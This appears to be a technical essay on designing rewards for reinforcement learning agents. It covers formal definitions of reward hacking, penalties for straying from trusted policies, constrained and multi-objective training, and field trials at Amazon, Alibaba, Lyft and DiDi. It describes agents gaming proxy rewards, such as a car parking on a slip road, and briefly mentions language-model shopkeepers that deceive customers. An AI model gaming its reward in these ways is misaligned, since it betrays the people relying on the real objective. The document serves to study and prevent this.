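In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the average return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. They found that almost no useful proxies are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which would give the owner two points instead of one. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

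That holds only while the robot makes the same choice every day. The following numbers show what changes if it can choose at random.

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic on 60% of days and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first policy has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, so the proxy is hackable. Randomness lets the agent gain slightly on the proxy by giving up something the proxy leaves out.

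Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from it. This is true in every environment, because the average return is always a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent is in each situation. It remains true if we consider only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy.

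The outlook is better if the agent must choose from a fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argued that useful unhackable proxies then always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies differ in more than one way. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only rank them correctly, in reverse or as equal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Under it, a proxy is hackable if any harmful trade exists, even if training would never find it. They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the agent's policies or limiting how hard it optimises the proxy.

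### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies in practice. They imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with the true objective there. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times.

Their definition therefore needs a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. An agent trained on the proxy is hacking it if the agent gets a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Even an agent that barely beats a poor base policy doesn't count as hacking under this definition.

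The stranded car fits the new definition well. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road, so speed and journey time are correlated in their traffic. The agent enters a situation that human drivers avoid, and the correlation no longer holds there. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the merging case, but they measured it on agents in training. A proxy can therefore look good or bad depending on whose driving the designer measures.

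Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two rewards. The gains are in standard deviations, which measure how much each reward normally varies under the base policy. *D*, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. It is 0 when these frequencies are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy more often reaches situations or takes actions that are rare under the base policy.

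Suppose that *r* is 0.8, that human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the slip road, and that the agent differs from them in no other way that matters. If the agent spends 2% of its time there, *D* is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the agent spends half its time there, *D* is about 24, and the proxy has to rise by almost three standard deviations to guarantee a true gain.

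The remedy is to train with a penalty that grows with *D*. The table gives the true returns of several policies (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

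Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks, and the penalty for straying from a trusted policy prevented this each time. In traffic and insulin dosing, training with the penalty also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. In the epidemic task, it achieved only 11%. The proxy there left out the political harm of restrictions, and staying close to a trusted policy can't supply that information.

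These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return, but a designer who can't measure the true return couldn't choose it that way. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base policy either, because a strong enough penalty just reproduces that policy.

How the designer measures closeness between policies matters. In insulin dosing, a penalty on differences in individual actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. This penalty treats giving a little less insulin each time as a small change, even though the reductions add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Pan and colleagues had a similar difficulty detecting bad agents by comparing the agents' actions with those of a trusted one. In the merging case, two of their three detectors did barely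 better than guessing.

### When a proxy is acceptable

A designer should first find out why the real outcome won't work as a reward. If the only problem is that the agent learns from it too slowly, the designer may be able to fix that without changing the objective, by giving the agent more practice, starting it with a competent policy or using potential-based shaping. A proxy makes more sense when the real outcome is hard to measure or arrives too late, or when those fixes have failed.

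Before training, the designer should calculate the returns for behaviour that no human driver would show, such as waiting at a green light, circling, or sacrificing one vehicle to speed up the others. Recorded human driving can't reveal these problems because it doesn't include such behaviour. Capping the total reward removes the incentive to wait for more points. If hint rewards are multiplied by progress instead of added to it, a parked car gets no reward.

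During training, someone has to keep measuring the real outcome on a sample of trips, even if it is too slow or expensive to use as the reward. Training should stop if the real outcome gets worse while the proxy improves. The designer should test the proxy again after enlarging the network, training for longer or improving the sensors, because a proxy that was safe with a weaker agent may not be safe with a stronger one. Where real measurements are rare, the agent should stay close to a trusted policy, and the designer should compare the situations the agent and the trusted policy get into as well as their actions. Staying close to the trusted policy also prevents the agent from finding some improvements that nobody has thought of.

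The final choice between trained agents needs a different measure from their training reward. For example, the truck could learn from points for speed, while the haulier picks the agent with the lowest full cost per delivery, including a realistic price for crashes.

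## How to keep objectives separate and set hard limits

A reward that adds up several objectives fixes their weights before training, so changing a weight usually means training a new agent. But electricity prices change, and a haulier and a cyclist may never agree on the cost of a crash. A designer can avoid retraining by keeping the objectives separate during training and choosing their weights afterwards. If no benefit would justify some outcome, the designer can set a limit on it instead of giving it a weight.

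### A truck with adjustable weights

Pathare and colleagues (2026) gave the truck three separate rewards at every step, all in euros. The first is 4.41 for arriving and −1,000 for a collision. The second subtracts the driver's wage, and the third the cost of electricity.

The policy receives three weights, which add up to 1, along with its observations of the road. A neural network scores each of the eight possible actions separately for each objective, and the policy uses the weights to combine the scores and choose an action. The haulier can therefore change how the truck drives without retraining the policy. Equal weights correspond to the real euro amounts. If the price of electricity doubled, the haulier could give electricity twice the weight of each of the other two objectives.

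The useful policies are those on the Pareto front, where no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. On an empty road, for example, one trained policy cost 2.20 euros in wages and 1.63 in electricity, while a faster one cost 1.80 and 2.35. Either could be better, depending on the weights.

Training can't cover every weighting, so the algorithm looks for the one where a new policy would help most. Each policy it has already learned is the best so far for some range of weightings, and the most room for improvement is always at a corner where these ranges meet. Suppose the algorithm had only the two policies above, and ignore arrival. Both have a weighted cost of about 2.00 when wages have a weight of 0.64 and electricity 0.36, so that weighting is a corner. A third policy that spends 1.98 on wages and 1.76 on electricity would lower the weighted cost there to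 1.90. The algorithm roughly estimates the possible gain at every corner and trains next where the estimate is largest. It also keeps training on earlier weightings so that the network retains what it has learned.

### What the truck learned

Pathare and colleagues trained the truck for a million steps at each of three traffic densities. They then tested 500 evenly spaced weightings on five trips each, discarded any policy that had a collision, and plotted the Pareto front for wages and electricity.

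| Traffic | Policies plotted | Arrived on all five trips | Never arrived | Lowest cost per metre (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0.0012 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 1 | 0.0012 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 3 | 0.0012 |

The lowest cost, 0.0012 euros per metre, matches the analytical optimum of 3.68 euros for the 3,000 metres at the cheapest steady speed. The match is only approximate, because the rounded figure covers anything from about 3.45 to 3.75 euros per trip. But the cheapest successful policy on the empty road cost 3.74 euros, less than 2% above the optimum.

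The formula fitted faster policies less well. A policy that averaged 23 metres per second cost 4.15 euros, while the formula gives about 3.68 euros for a steady 23 metres per second. Pathare and colleagues suggest that small changes in speed explain part of the gap, because they affect energy use more when the truck is going fast.

Some policies on the front hardly move. One covered 341 metres before time ran out and cost 2.95 euros, less than any completed trip. It is on the front because the front is based only on wages and electricity. A haulier choosing from the chart therefore has to check the arrival rate as well.

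The published results don't list the weights behind each policy, so they don't show how the truck drives at equal weights, the setting that matches real prices. It may well stand still, because the discount factor of 0.98 shrinks the payment at the end of a 142-second trip from 4.41 to about 0.25 euros. By a new calculation, a crash-free trip at real prices then returns about −0.99 euros, less than the −0.68 for standing still until the time limit. If wages and electricity have equal weights, driving has the higher return only when the weight on arrival is more than about 2.2 times theirs.

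The earlier truck barely moved when it was trained on plain costs and revenues. The new results show that one network can learn many useful trade-offs at weights that don't match real prices, but they don't show that keeping the objectives separate solves the truck's problem at real prices.

### What five trips can show about safety

Arrival and crashes share one component, so raising its weight makes both count more. This is safer than multiplying only the payment for arrival, as the earlier study did, but changing the weights cannot raise the cost of a crash relative to that payment. Even with all the weight on this component and no discounting, driving has a higher return than staying parked as long as the truck crashes less often than about once every 680 km.

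Shifting weight to the running costs also makes crashes count for less. With a weight of 0.2 on the component that covers both arrival and crashes, and 0.4 on each of the other two, a crash counts the same as 500 euros of wages. A fourth component just for crashes would let the haulier change the other weights without this side effect.

Five trips are enough to estimate the running costs of a policy that always arrives, because those costs varied little between trips. They give much less information about the crash rate. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five trips without a crash. With 95% confidence, five trips without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 45%.

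Selecting only the policies that had no crashes makes the problem worse. If the policies from all 500 weightings crashed on 20% of their trips, about 164 would still pass the test by luck. Showing that a policy crashes on fewer than 0.8% of trips would take about 370 trips without a crash. Showing that it crashes no more often than sober 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash roughly once per 75,000 km, would take about 75,000 trips without a crash.

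The average score over 50 test weightings gives some better evidence. It was −0.30 for the new method and −22.7 for an existing algorithm. The score multiplies each cost by its weight, and the weights add up to 1, so wages and electricity can lower it by only about 3 euros a trip. The existing algorithm must therefore have had crashes. The new method probably had few, but an average score can't show that any particular policy is safe.

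### Limits and the prices they imply

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one return while keeping another total, such as crashes, within a limit. A common method uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

profit − λ × (crash rate − limit)

The multiplier λ is never negative. During training, the agent tries to maximise the whole expression, while λ rises if the crash rate is above the limit and falls if it is below.

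Suppose a truck has two possible policies and the limit is 5 crashes per 10,000 trips. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Profit per trip before crash costs (euros) | Crashes per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50 | 8 |
| Careful | 0.40 | 2 |

At first λ is zero, so the agent drives fast and exceeds the limit on crashes. As λ rises, the penalty for each crash grows. Driving carefully gives up 0.10 euros per trip to avoid 0.0006 crashes, so it becomes the better choice once λ passes 0.10/0.0006, or about 167 euros per crash.

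The limit therefore implies a price of 167 euros per crash, which a designer can compare with the actual harm. The US regulator's figure for a truck crash without injuries is 49,398 dollars, so this limit is far too loose. Setting a price also implies a limit on crashes. If the designer had set a price of 100 euros per crash, the agent would have driven fast and crashed 8 times per 10,000 trips. At 1,000 euros, it would have crashed twice.

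*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit on average power and learns the penalty weight λ that each vehicle and task needs to meet it. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a model once, then traces out the Pareto front by trying a range of values for λ. A learned λ is only an estimate. In a small carbon-limited production problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), λ settled at 1.40, while the correct value was 1.20.

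Knowing the correct price may not be enough to find the best policy. At 167 euros per crash, the fast and careful policies score the same, and so does any mixture of the two. The best policy within the limit is to drive fast on half of all trips, which gives 5 crashes per 10,000 trips and a profit of 0.45 euros, but at this price it scores no higher than the other mixtures. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that this is a general feature of constrained problems. In training, the agent may keep switching between extremes while λ swings up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy in which λ also responds to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing.

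Szepesvári adds that random choices are hard to justify to customers and to anyone who has to explain the system's behaviour. Suppose the haulier rules them out and has a third policy, with a profit of 0.44 euros and 5 crashes per 10,000 trips. This is now the best policy within the limit, but it doesn't have the highest score at any crash price. The fast policy scores higher when the price is below 167 euros, and the careful one does when it is above. Setting a limit can therefore lead to a policy that would not be chosen at any fixed price.

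Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should use limits for anything non-negotiable. They trained a classifier and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried brought the average within a percentage point of that target. When they let the multiplier, the weight on the limit, adjust itself, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried came that close.

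Ramirez and colleagues' best argument for hard limits is that they improve accountability. Anyone can check whether a truck met a stated limit, and loosening the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They still prefer penalties for things people are willing to trade off, and they warn that an agent that meets a limit in training may not meet it on new data. For example, a truck that stays within its crash limit in light traffic could exceed it in heavy traffic.

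### Forbidding actions

A limit on the average crash rate still allows individual trips to be unsafe. A filter removes dangerous actions before the agent makes each decision.

The 2026 truck's lane-change filter checked the gap to the vehicle ahead until the truck had left its old lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane, and the gap to the vehicle behind when the truck entered that lane. If any gap was too small, the filter reduced the probability of choosing the lane change to practically zero. In medium traffic, training without the filter produced fewer collision-free policies on the Pareto front.

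The filter can't prevent every crash, because it covers only lane changes and assumes that other vehicles keep their speed while the truck moves across.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override with an adjustable penalty for agents that choose how long to wait before updating a machine's controls. The override replaced any choice that a safety check predicted would break a hard limit, which prevented violations by design. With the penalty, even the best saved agents broke the limit in about 8% of cases on a simulated pendulum and 35% on a simulated quadrotor drone. They also updated the controls more often, so they were no more efficient.

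### Ranking the rules

A filter can also block the least bad option. If a pedestrian steps in front of the truck, changing lanes may be the best choice even when the gap behind is smaller than the filter allows. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes ranked rules for such situations. Because the vehicle may have to break some rule, it excludes no option and compares the violations.

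*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares possible paths by the most important rule that each one breaks. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, a path that crosses the lane marking beats one that hits a pedestrian, however much time the second would save.

The ranking of objectives depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and allows their order to change. Its own orders are only reference points, so someone still has to decide which order applies in each situation.

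Strict ranking also works badly for small risks. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a "safety first" preference under which any chance of disaster is worse than any safe outcome. A truck with this preference would never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk and parking carries almost none. The designer could treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but that brings back the need to choose a limit. Ranking is more practical for rules that the truck can usually obey in full, because the lower-ranked rules can then decide between the remaining options.

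### Can one number hold everything?

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can express all of this. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they argue can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

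Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a weighted sum misses some of the best trade-offs, such as the third policy above, and that no single number can represent a strict ranking. They also point out that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change. The truck with adjustable weights is an example, although it still uses a weighted sum.

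*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions that people's preferences between outcomes, including gambles, must meet for a single reward number to be enough. The preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, and treat delays consistently. Hard limits and rankings of objectives break the other two conditions.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse the preference between them. Under the limit of 5 crashes per 10,000 trips, the careful policy is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit. If we replace half the trips under each policy with careful trips, the careful policy stays the same and earns 0.40 euros, but the fast one becomes a mixture that meets the limit and earns 0.45. The preference reverses, so no single reward can represent these preferences. *Illuminating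 the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends this argument to animals, whose goals can include minimum requirements.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. The safety-first preference breaks this condition because no chance of disaster is small enough to be worth a higher profit. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a ranked pair of numbers can represent this preference, with the probability of safety first and the ordinary return second.

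These results are about what a reward can express in general. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knows the environment, and knows it won't change, may find a single reward that works. In the two-policy example, a crash price of 1,000 euros keeps the truck within its limit. In heavier traffic, the same price might lead to a different crash rate, but the limit would still be the one people had agreed to.

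Keeping objectives separate is also useful when nobody can write down the rewards. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward for each objective from human feedback, because a single learned score can mix up different reasons for liking a result.

### Who picks the weights

Pathare and colleagues let the user set the weights, and for a freight truck the user would normally be the haulier. Other people have little reason to object to whatever trade-off the haulier chooses between wages and electricity. Crashes are different, because the reward counts only the haulier's own share of the damage, and no choice of weights can properly account for injuries to other people.

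Suppose the truck in the invented example could drive even more carefully, with 1 crash per 10,000 trips and a profit of 0.20 euros per trip. Compared with the careful policy, this costs 0.20 euros and avoids 0.0001 crashes per trip, which works out to 2,000 euros per crash avoided. A haulier who pays 1,000 euros for each crash would reject the change, but anyone who counted the full damage, at tens of thousands of euros per crash, would accept it.

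The haulier therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide how much risk other people face. A regulator could set a limit of 1 crash per 10,000 trips, and the haulier could then choose the weights for wages and electricity within that limit. Before settling on a limit, the regulator should work out the price per crash it implies, since a limit of 5 would have implied a price of only 167 euros.

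## Choosing rewards for stock control and vehicle dispatch

Stock control and dispatch suit economic rewards better than driving does. A shop has an invoice for everything it buys and a receipt for everything it sells, and a ride-hailing company has a record of every fare. Payments are also frequent, whereas the truck received only one, at the end of its trip. A bad order costs a shop far less than hundreds of times the profit on a good one, so an agent can make mistakes early in training without learning that doing nothing is safest.

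Some outcomes never appear in the accounts, so they have no price to use in the reward. A customer who finds an empty shelf may not come back. A driver may resent crossing town for a short trip, and a passenger in a quiet suburb may give up on the service.

### How many to order

Suppose a shop can order a seasonal item only once. It buys each unit for 6 euros, sells it for 10 and clears leftovers for 2. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so between 80 and 120 customers want the item about two thirds of the time.

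One more item in the order earns 4 euros if someone buys it and loses 4 if nobody does. The shop should keep adding items until the expected gain from the next one equals the expected loss. At that point

chance that the order covers demand = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover)

With these prices the chance is 4/8, or 50%, so the best order is 100. On average the shop then turns away 8 customers and has 8 items left over. Selling exactly what customers wanted would have earned 400 euros, but the lost sales cost about 32 euros in total and so do the leftover items, so the expected profit is about 336 euros.

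Many managers set a service level instead, such as a 95% chance that nobody finds the shelf empty, which requires an order of about 133 items. On average, the shop then turns away only 0.4 customers but has 33 items left over, and its expected profit falls to about 265 euros. An agent trained to meet this service level would order 133 items rather than the 100 it would order if trained on profit.

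The larger order is right if a missed sale costs 76 euros instead of 4, because 76/(76 + 4) is 95%. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Chance that nobody finds the shelf empty | Order | Expected profit (euros) | Cost of a missed sale that would justify it (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 336 | 4 |
| 90% | 126 | 290 | 36 |
| 95% | 133 | 265 | 76 |
| 99% | 147 | 213 | 396 |

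A service level therefore implies a price for each missed sale, much as a limit on crashes implies a price per crash. Of the 76 euros, 4 are the lost profit on the sale and 72 are the damage to future business, equal to the profit on 18 later purchases. That figure could be right for a regular customer but probably not for a tourist. If the damage is 72 euros, ordering 100 costs the shop about 575 euros in future business, which turns the profit of 336 euros into a loss of 238. Ordering 133 still leaves a profit of 235 euros after counting that damage.

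Some people use "95% service" to mean that 95% of customers get the item, which an order of 107 achieves. That order would be best if a missed sale cost about 7 euros, so two managers who agree on 95% but define it differently may be assuming costs for a missed sale that differ tenfold.

### Training on cash at Amazon

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an agent to order stock for Amazon. Its weekly reward for each product is

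price × units sold − purchase cost × units ordered

This is a straightforward economic reward. The agent chooses only order quantities, so unlike the language-model shopkeepers in the next section, it can't increase its cash by deceiving anyone.

Most leftover stock at Amazon can still be sold the following week, which raises the best service level. In a standard formula that Madeka and colleagues used for comparison, the only cost of a leftover is the delay in getting the money back, calculated as the purchase price times one minus the discount factor. With the shop's prices and a weekly discount factor of 0.99, that is 6 cents instead of 4 euros. The best service level is then 4/4.06, or 98.5%, even without an allowance for lost custom. A manager's high target may therefore just reflect cheap storage. Unlike in the truck example, the discount factor here represents the cost of having money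 tied up in stock.

Madeka and colleagues trained the agent on historical data. They assumed that Amazon's orders don't affect demand, prices or delivery times, so they could replay past weeks and calculate what any other order would have earned. Sales records understate demand when a product has sold out, so the team estimated the missing demand from page views. For example, if 2% of views normally lead to a sale and a sold-out product gets 500 views, the simulator adds 10 units to demand.

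Replaying history also makes learning easier. Next week's stock is this week's stock plus deliveries minus sales, so a program can calculate how a small change to the policy would have changed the total cash and adjust the policy accordingly. The truck's algorithm had to learn the effects of its actions by trying them.

Madeka and colleagues used data on a sample of 80,000 products, with 104 weeks for training and the last 19 weeks for testing. They compared each policy with an imaginary buyer who knew the future. Starting with the stock left by a standard ordering formula, the agent earned 79% as much as that buyer, while the formula earned 65%.

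A field trial at Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the agent and the company's existing system for 26 weeks. The agent held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no significant change in revenue. This is good evidence that a cash reward can teach behaviour that is useful outside a simulator. But Amazon reported only revenue and stock levels, not what customers wanted or how many left disappointed.

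The reward and the simulator also both leave out future sales lost when customers find an item sold out. If orders don't affect demand, those customers are just as likely to return next week. The trial could easily miss this loss because it divided products, not customers, between the two systems, so someone who gave up on Amazon would buy less from both groups.

### Where to put knowledge about good ordering

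Researchers have also built knowledge of good ordering into the training. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), a later paper from Amazon, penalises policies that violate properties proved for the best policy, according to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026). One such rule would be that a shop with more stock should never order more than one with less. If the rule holds for the best policy, that policy never incurs the penalty and so remains the best.

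De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022), in *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, used existing rules of thumb to shape the rewards of an agent managing perishable goods. This problem is hard to learn because the agent has to consider the age of the stock as well as the amount, which multiplies the number of possible situations. They used potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and showed that it can make training steadier and improve the policy the agent learns. They add that steadier training may help people trust an agent whose reasoning they can't inspect.

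However, shaping doesn't change what the goods are worth. In the shop example, if leftovers spoil and bring in nothing, each one costs 6 euros and the best order falls from 100 to about 95. A designer who also cares about wasted food has to add a price for waste to the reward.

Xie and colleagues built the knowledge into the policy and didn't change the reward. Their neural network for Alibaba chooses a target for total stock, and the order is the target minus what the warehouse already has or is due to receive. The network calculates the target from recent and forecast sales, so products that sell well automatically get larger orders. When the same algorithm ran on Alibaba's historical data without these two changes, the share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher, and it held stock about 6 days longer. Both versions used the same reward, so the reward didn't cause the bad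 orders.

### Alibaba's price for an empty shelf

Textbook rewards subtract one cost for each unit of unmet demand and another for each unit left over. Xie and colleagues consider both costs hard to determine in practice, partly because a shop can't see the demand it failed to meet. For its simulator, Alibaba estimates unmet demand from the time of day when the stock ran out, but it doesn't assign that demand a cost.

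The agent's reward instead combines two proxies: the share of days that end with the product out of stock and the average time a unit stays in the warehouse. In the training for the historical tests, lowering the share of stockout days by one percentage point counted as much as cutting the average time in the warehouse by about two days.

A rough new calculation can convert that exchange rate into money. For a product that costs 100 yuan to supply and sells ten units a day, two days of extra stock tie up 2,000 yuan. Alibaba's savings estimate implies a cost of capital of 3.8% a year, so the extra stock costs 76 yuan a year. The reward treats this as equal to one percentage point of stockouts, or 3.65 days a year. It therefore treats each day that ends in a stockout as a loss of about 21 yuan, for a product whose daily sales cost 1,000 yuan to supply.

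If the profit on each unit is more than 21 yuan, losing a single sale costs more than that. The exchange rate makes sense only if warehouse space, ageing stock and other holding costs are much larger than the cost of capital, or if few customers are lost on such days. Alibaba's managers may well have considered such costs, but an exchange rate between stockouts and days in the warehouse doesn't show them. The weights also follow the company's goals for different products, with more emphasis on availability for bestsellers and on turnover for slow sellers.

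The field results are good, though the comparisons are weaker than Amazon's. In July 2024 Alibaba tried the system on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, the stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and time in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of the old system using the actual delivery times. Time in the warehouse fell by one day for imported goods and two for domestic goods, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimated that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025 the agent was ordering for more than a million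 combinations of product and warehouse. Stockouts reflect customers' interests more closely than revenue does, but Alibaba published no measure of what its customers thought.

### Rewarding fares at Lyft

Dispatch has prices too, but each decision affects more people. When a ride-hailing company assigns a driver to one passenger, no one else nearby can use that driver.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Lyft that treats each driver as an agent. The reward is the driver's earnings from a trip, measured by the fare, and zero while the driver is idle. It excludes the driver's costs, such as fuel and wear on the car.

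Lyft's system continually estimates how much a driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. A trip's score is the fare plus the expected earnings at the destination, minus the expected earnings at the starting point. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect to earn 225 dollars. Suppose one passenger offers a 45-dollar trip to a busy district where the driver can expect another 200, and a second offers a 50-dollar trip to a quiet suburb where the driver can expect 140. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the first trip scores 20 and the second −35, so the first scores higher despite its lower fare. Every few seconds, Lyft picks the combination of matches with the highest total score.

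Testing such a system is difficult because all passengers draw on the same drivers. If half the passengers got the new system, it would also change where drivers were for the other half. In 2021 Lyft therefore switched whole regions between the old and new systems, choosing the order at random and reversing it the following week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the researchers needed each period to last more than four hours, and they discarded the data around each switch.

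The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%. Passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of trips with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The ratings are a modest sign that passengers liked the change, although they exclude people who never got a ride.

There is no comparable evidence for drivers. Azagirre and colleagues write that the system created "higher earnings opportunities for drivers", but their results report revenue, not driver pay, even though driver earnings were the reward. They also report no measure of what drivers wanted, such as a shorter drive to the pickup or a trip that ends near home.

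### Rewarding completed trips at DiDi

DiDi's newest field trials do report driver income. Whether to delay offering a particular passenger to a particular driver is a small decision with a large effect, and the trials concern delays made in case a better match turns up.

*EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) uses a hand-designed reward. A completed trip earns 1 point, and a cancellation loses points, more if the passenger cancels than if the driver does. Extra terms reward long delays that prevent bad matches, penalise delays to trips that would have gone well, and discourage delays when the passenger has already waited a long time. A separate limit, set at 1%, applies to unnecessary delays of trips that would have been completed.

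The researchers set a lower penalty for driver cancellations because passengers' bad experiences are harder to predict from past data, and they gave those experiences more weight to keep the agent sensitive to them. The difference can look like a judgement that drivers matter less, but that was not their stated reason. The weight therefore represents how much an outcome matters and also helps the agent learn, a mixture that Knox and colleagues criticised in driving rewards.

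*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this formula with a reward learned from past trips. If DiDi failed to match a passenger with one driver and a second driver then completed the trip, the second match counts as preferred. The method also compares completed trips with failures involving the same driver within an hour, or the same area at about the same time. The learned reward ranked 84.5% of new pairs in the expected order.

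DiDi tested both systems in five Brazilian cities with roughly 100,000 requests a day, alternating between the new and existing systems in 30-minute periods. It compared the hand-made reward with the older rules for 21 days starting in December 2025, and the learned reward with the hand-made one for 28 days starting at the end of May 2026.

| Measure | Hand-made reward, compared with older rules | Learned reward, compared with hand-made reward |
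|---|---|---|
| Completed trips | +0.49% | +0.57% |
| Driver income | +0.50% | +0.64% |
| Passenger cancels before a driver accepts | −1.95% | −1.85% |
| Passenger cancels after a driver accepts | −1.99% | −2.07% |
| Driver cancels | −0.92% (not significant) | −1.35% (not significant) |
| Time until a driver accepts | −1.80% | −0.20% (not significant) |

Completed trips and driver income rose in every city, though the gains were small. The 30-minute periods could be too short, since Lyft's measures took hours to settle. Delaying an offer takes effect faster than moving drivers around a city, so half an hour may be enough, but one period could still affect the next.

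When the hand-made reward included only the points for completed and cancelled trips, it produced 1.76% fewer completed trips than the older rules. The agent needed the extra terms to learn that delays are harmful. Unlike potential-based shaping, these terms are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so DiDi was right to check their effect on real trips.

Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of their training method. Two of the resulting agents completed 0.10% and 0.17% more trips than the existing system but reduced driver income by 0.26% and 0.37%. Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, but the results are a reason not to use completed trips as a proxy for what is good for drivers.

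A reward learned from "preferences" does not necessarily reveal what people want. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record successful trips, not stated satisfaction. A passenger who accepts a long wait because there is no bus counts as satisfied. The method also treats all failures alike, so it loses the distinction between passenger and driver cancellations that the hand-made reward made.

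*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third DiDi system, which learns the whole matching decision. Its measure of a good match includes driver responses, cancellations, completed trips, pickup time and the platform's revenue. DiDi tested it for 14 days in five cities outside China. The trial measured gross sales, completed trips and other outcomes, but not driver income, so it couldn't show whether drivers were losing money.

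### Drivers and quiet areas

Income is a better measure of drivers' interests than revenue, but it doesn't show whether drivers worked longer, drove further between trips or liked the work. None of these trials includes a survey of drivers.

Penalizing one thing drivers dislike is a poor substitute for finding out what they want. When Liu, Wan and Lu made the penalty for driver cancellations larger than the penalties for passenger cancellations, driver cancellations fell by 1.06% instead of 0.92%. But driver income rose by only 0.43% instead of 0.50%, and passenger cancellations after acceptance fell by only 1.20% instead of 1.99%.

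People in thinly served areas have even less influence on these rewards. Lyft's method draws drivers to places where drivers are scarce and many paying riders are waiting, which helps at a busy airport. A suburb with few requests has low expected earnings even if its residents badly need rides, so trips that end there score poorly.

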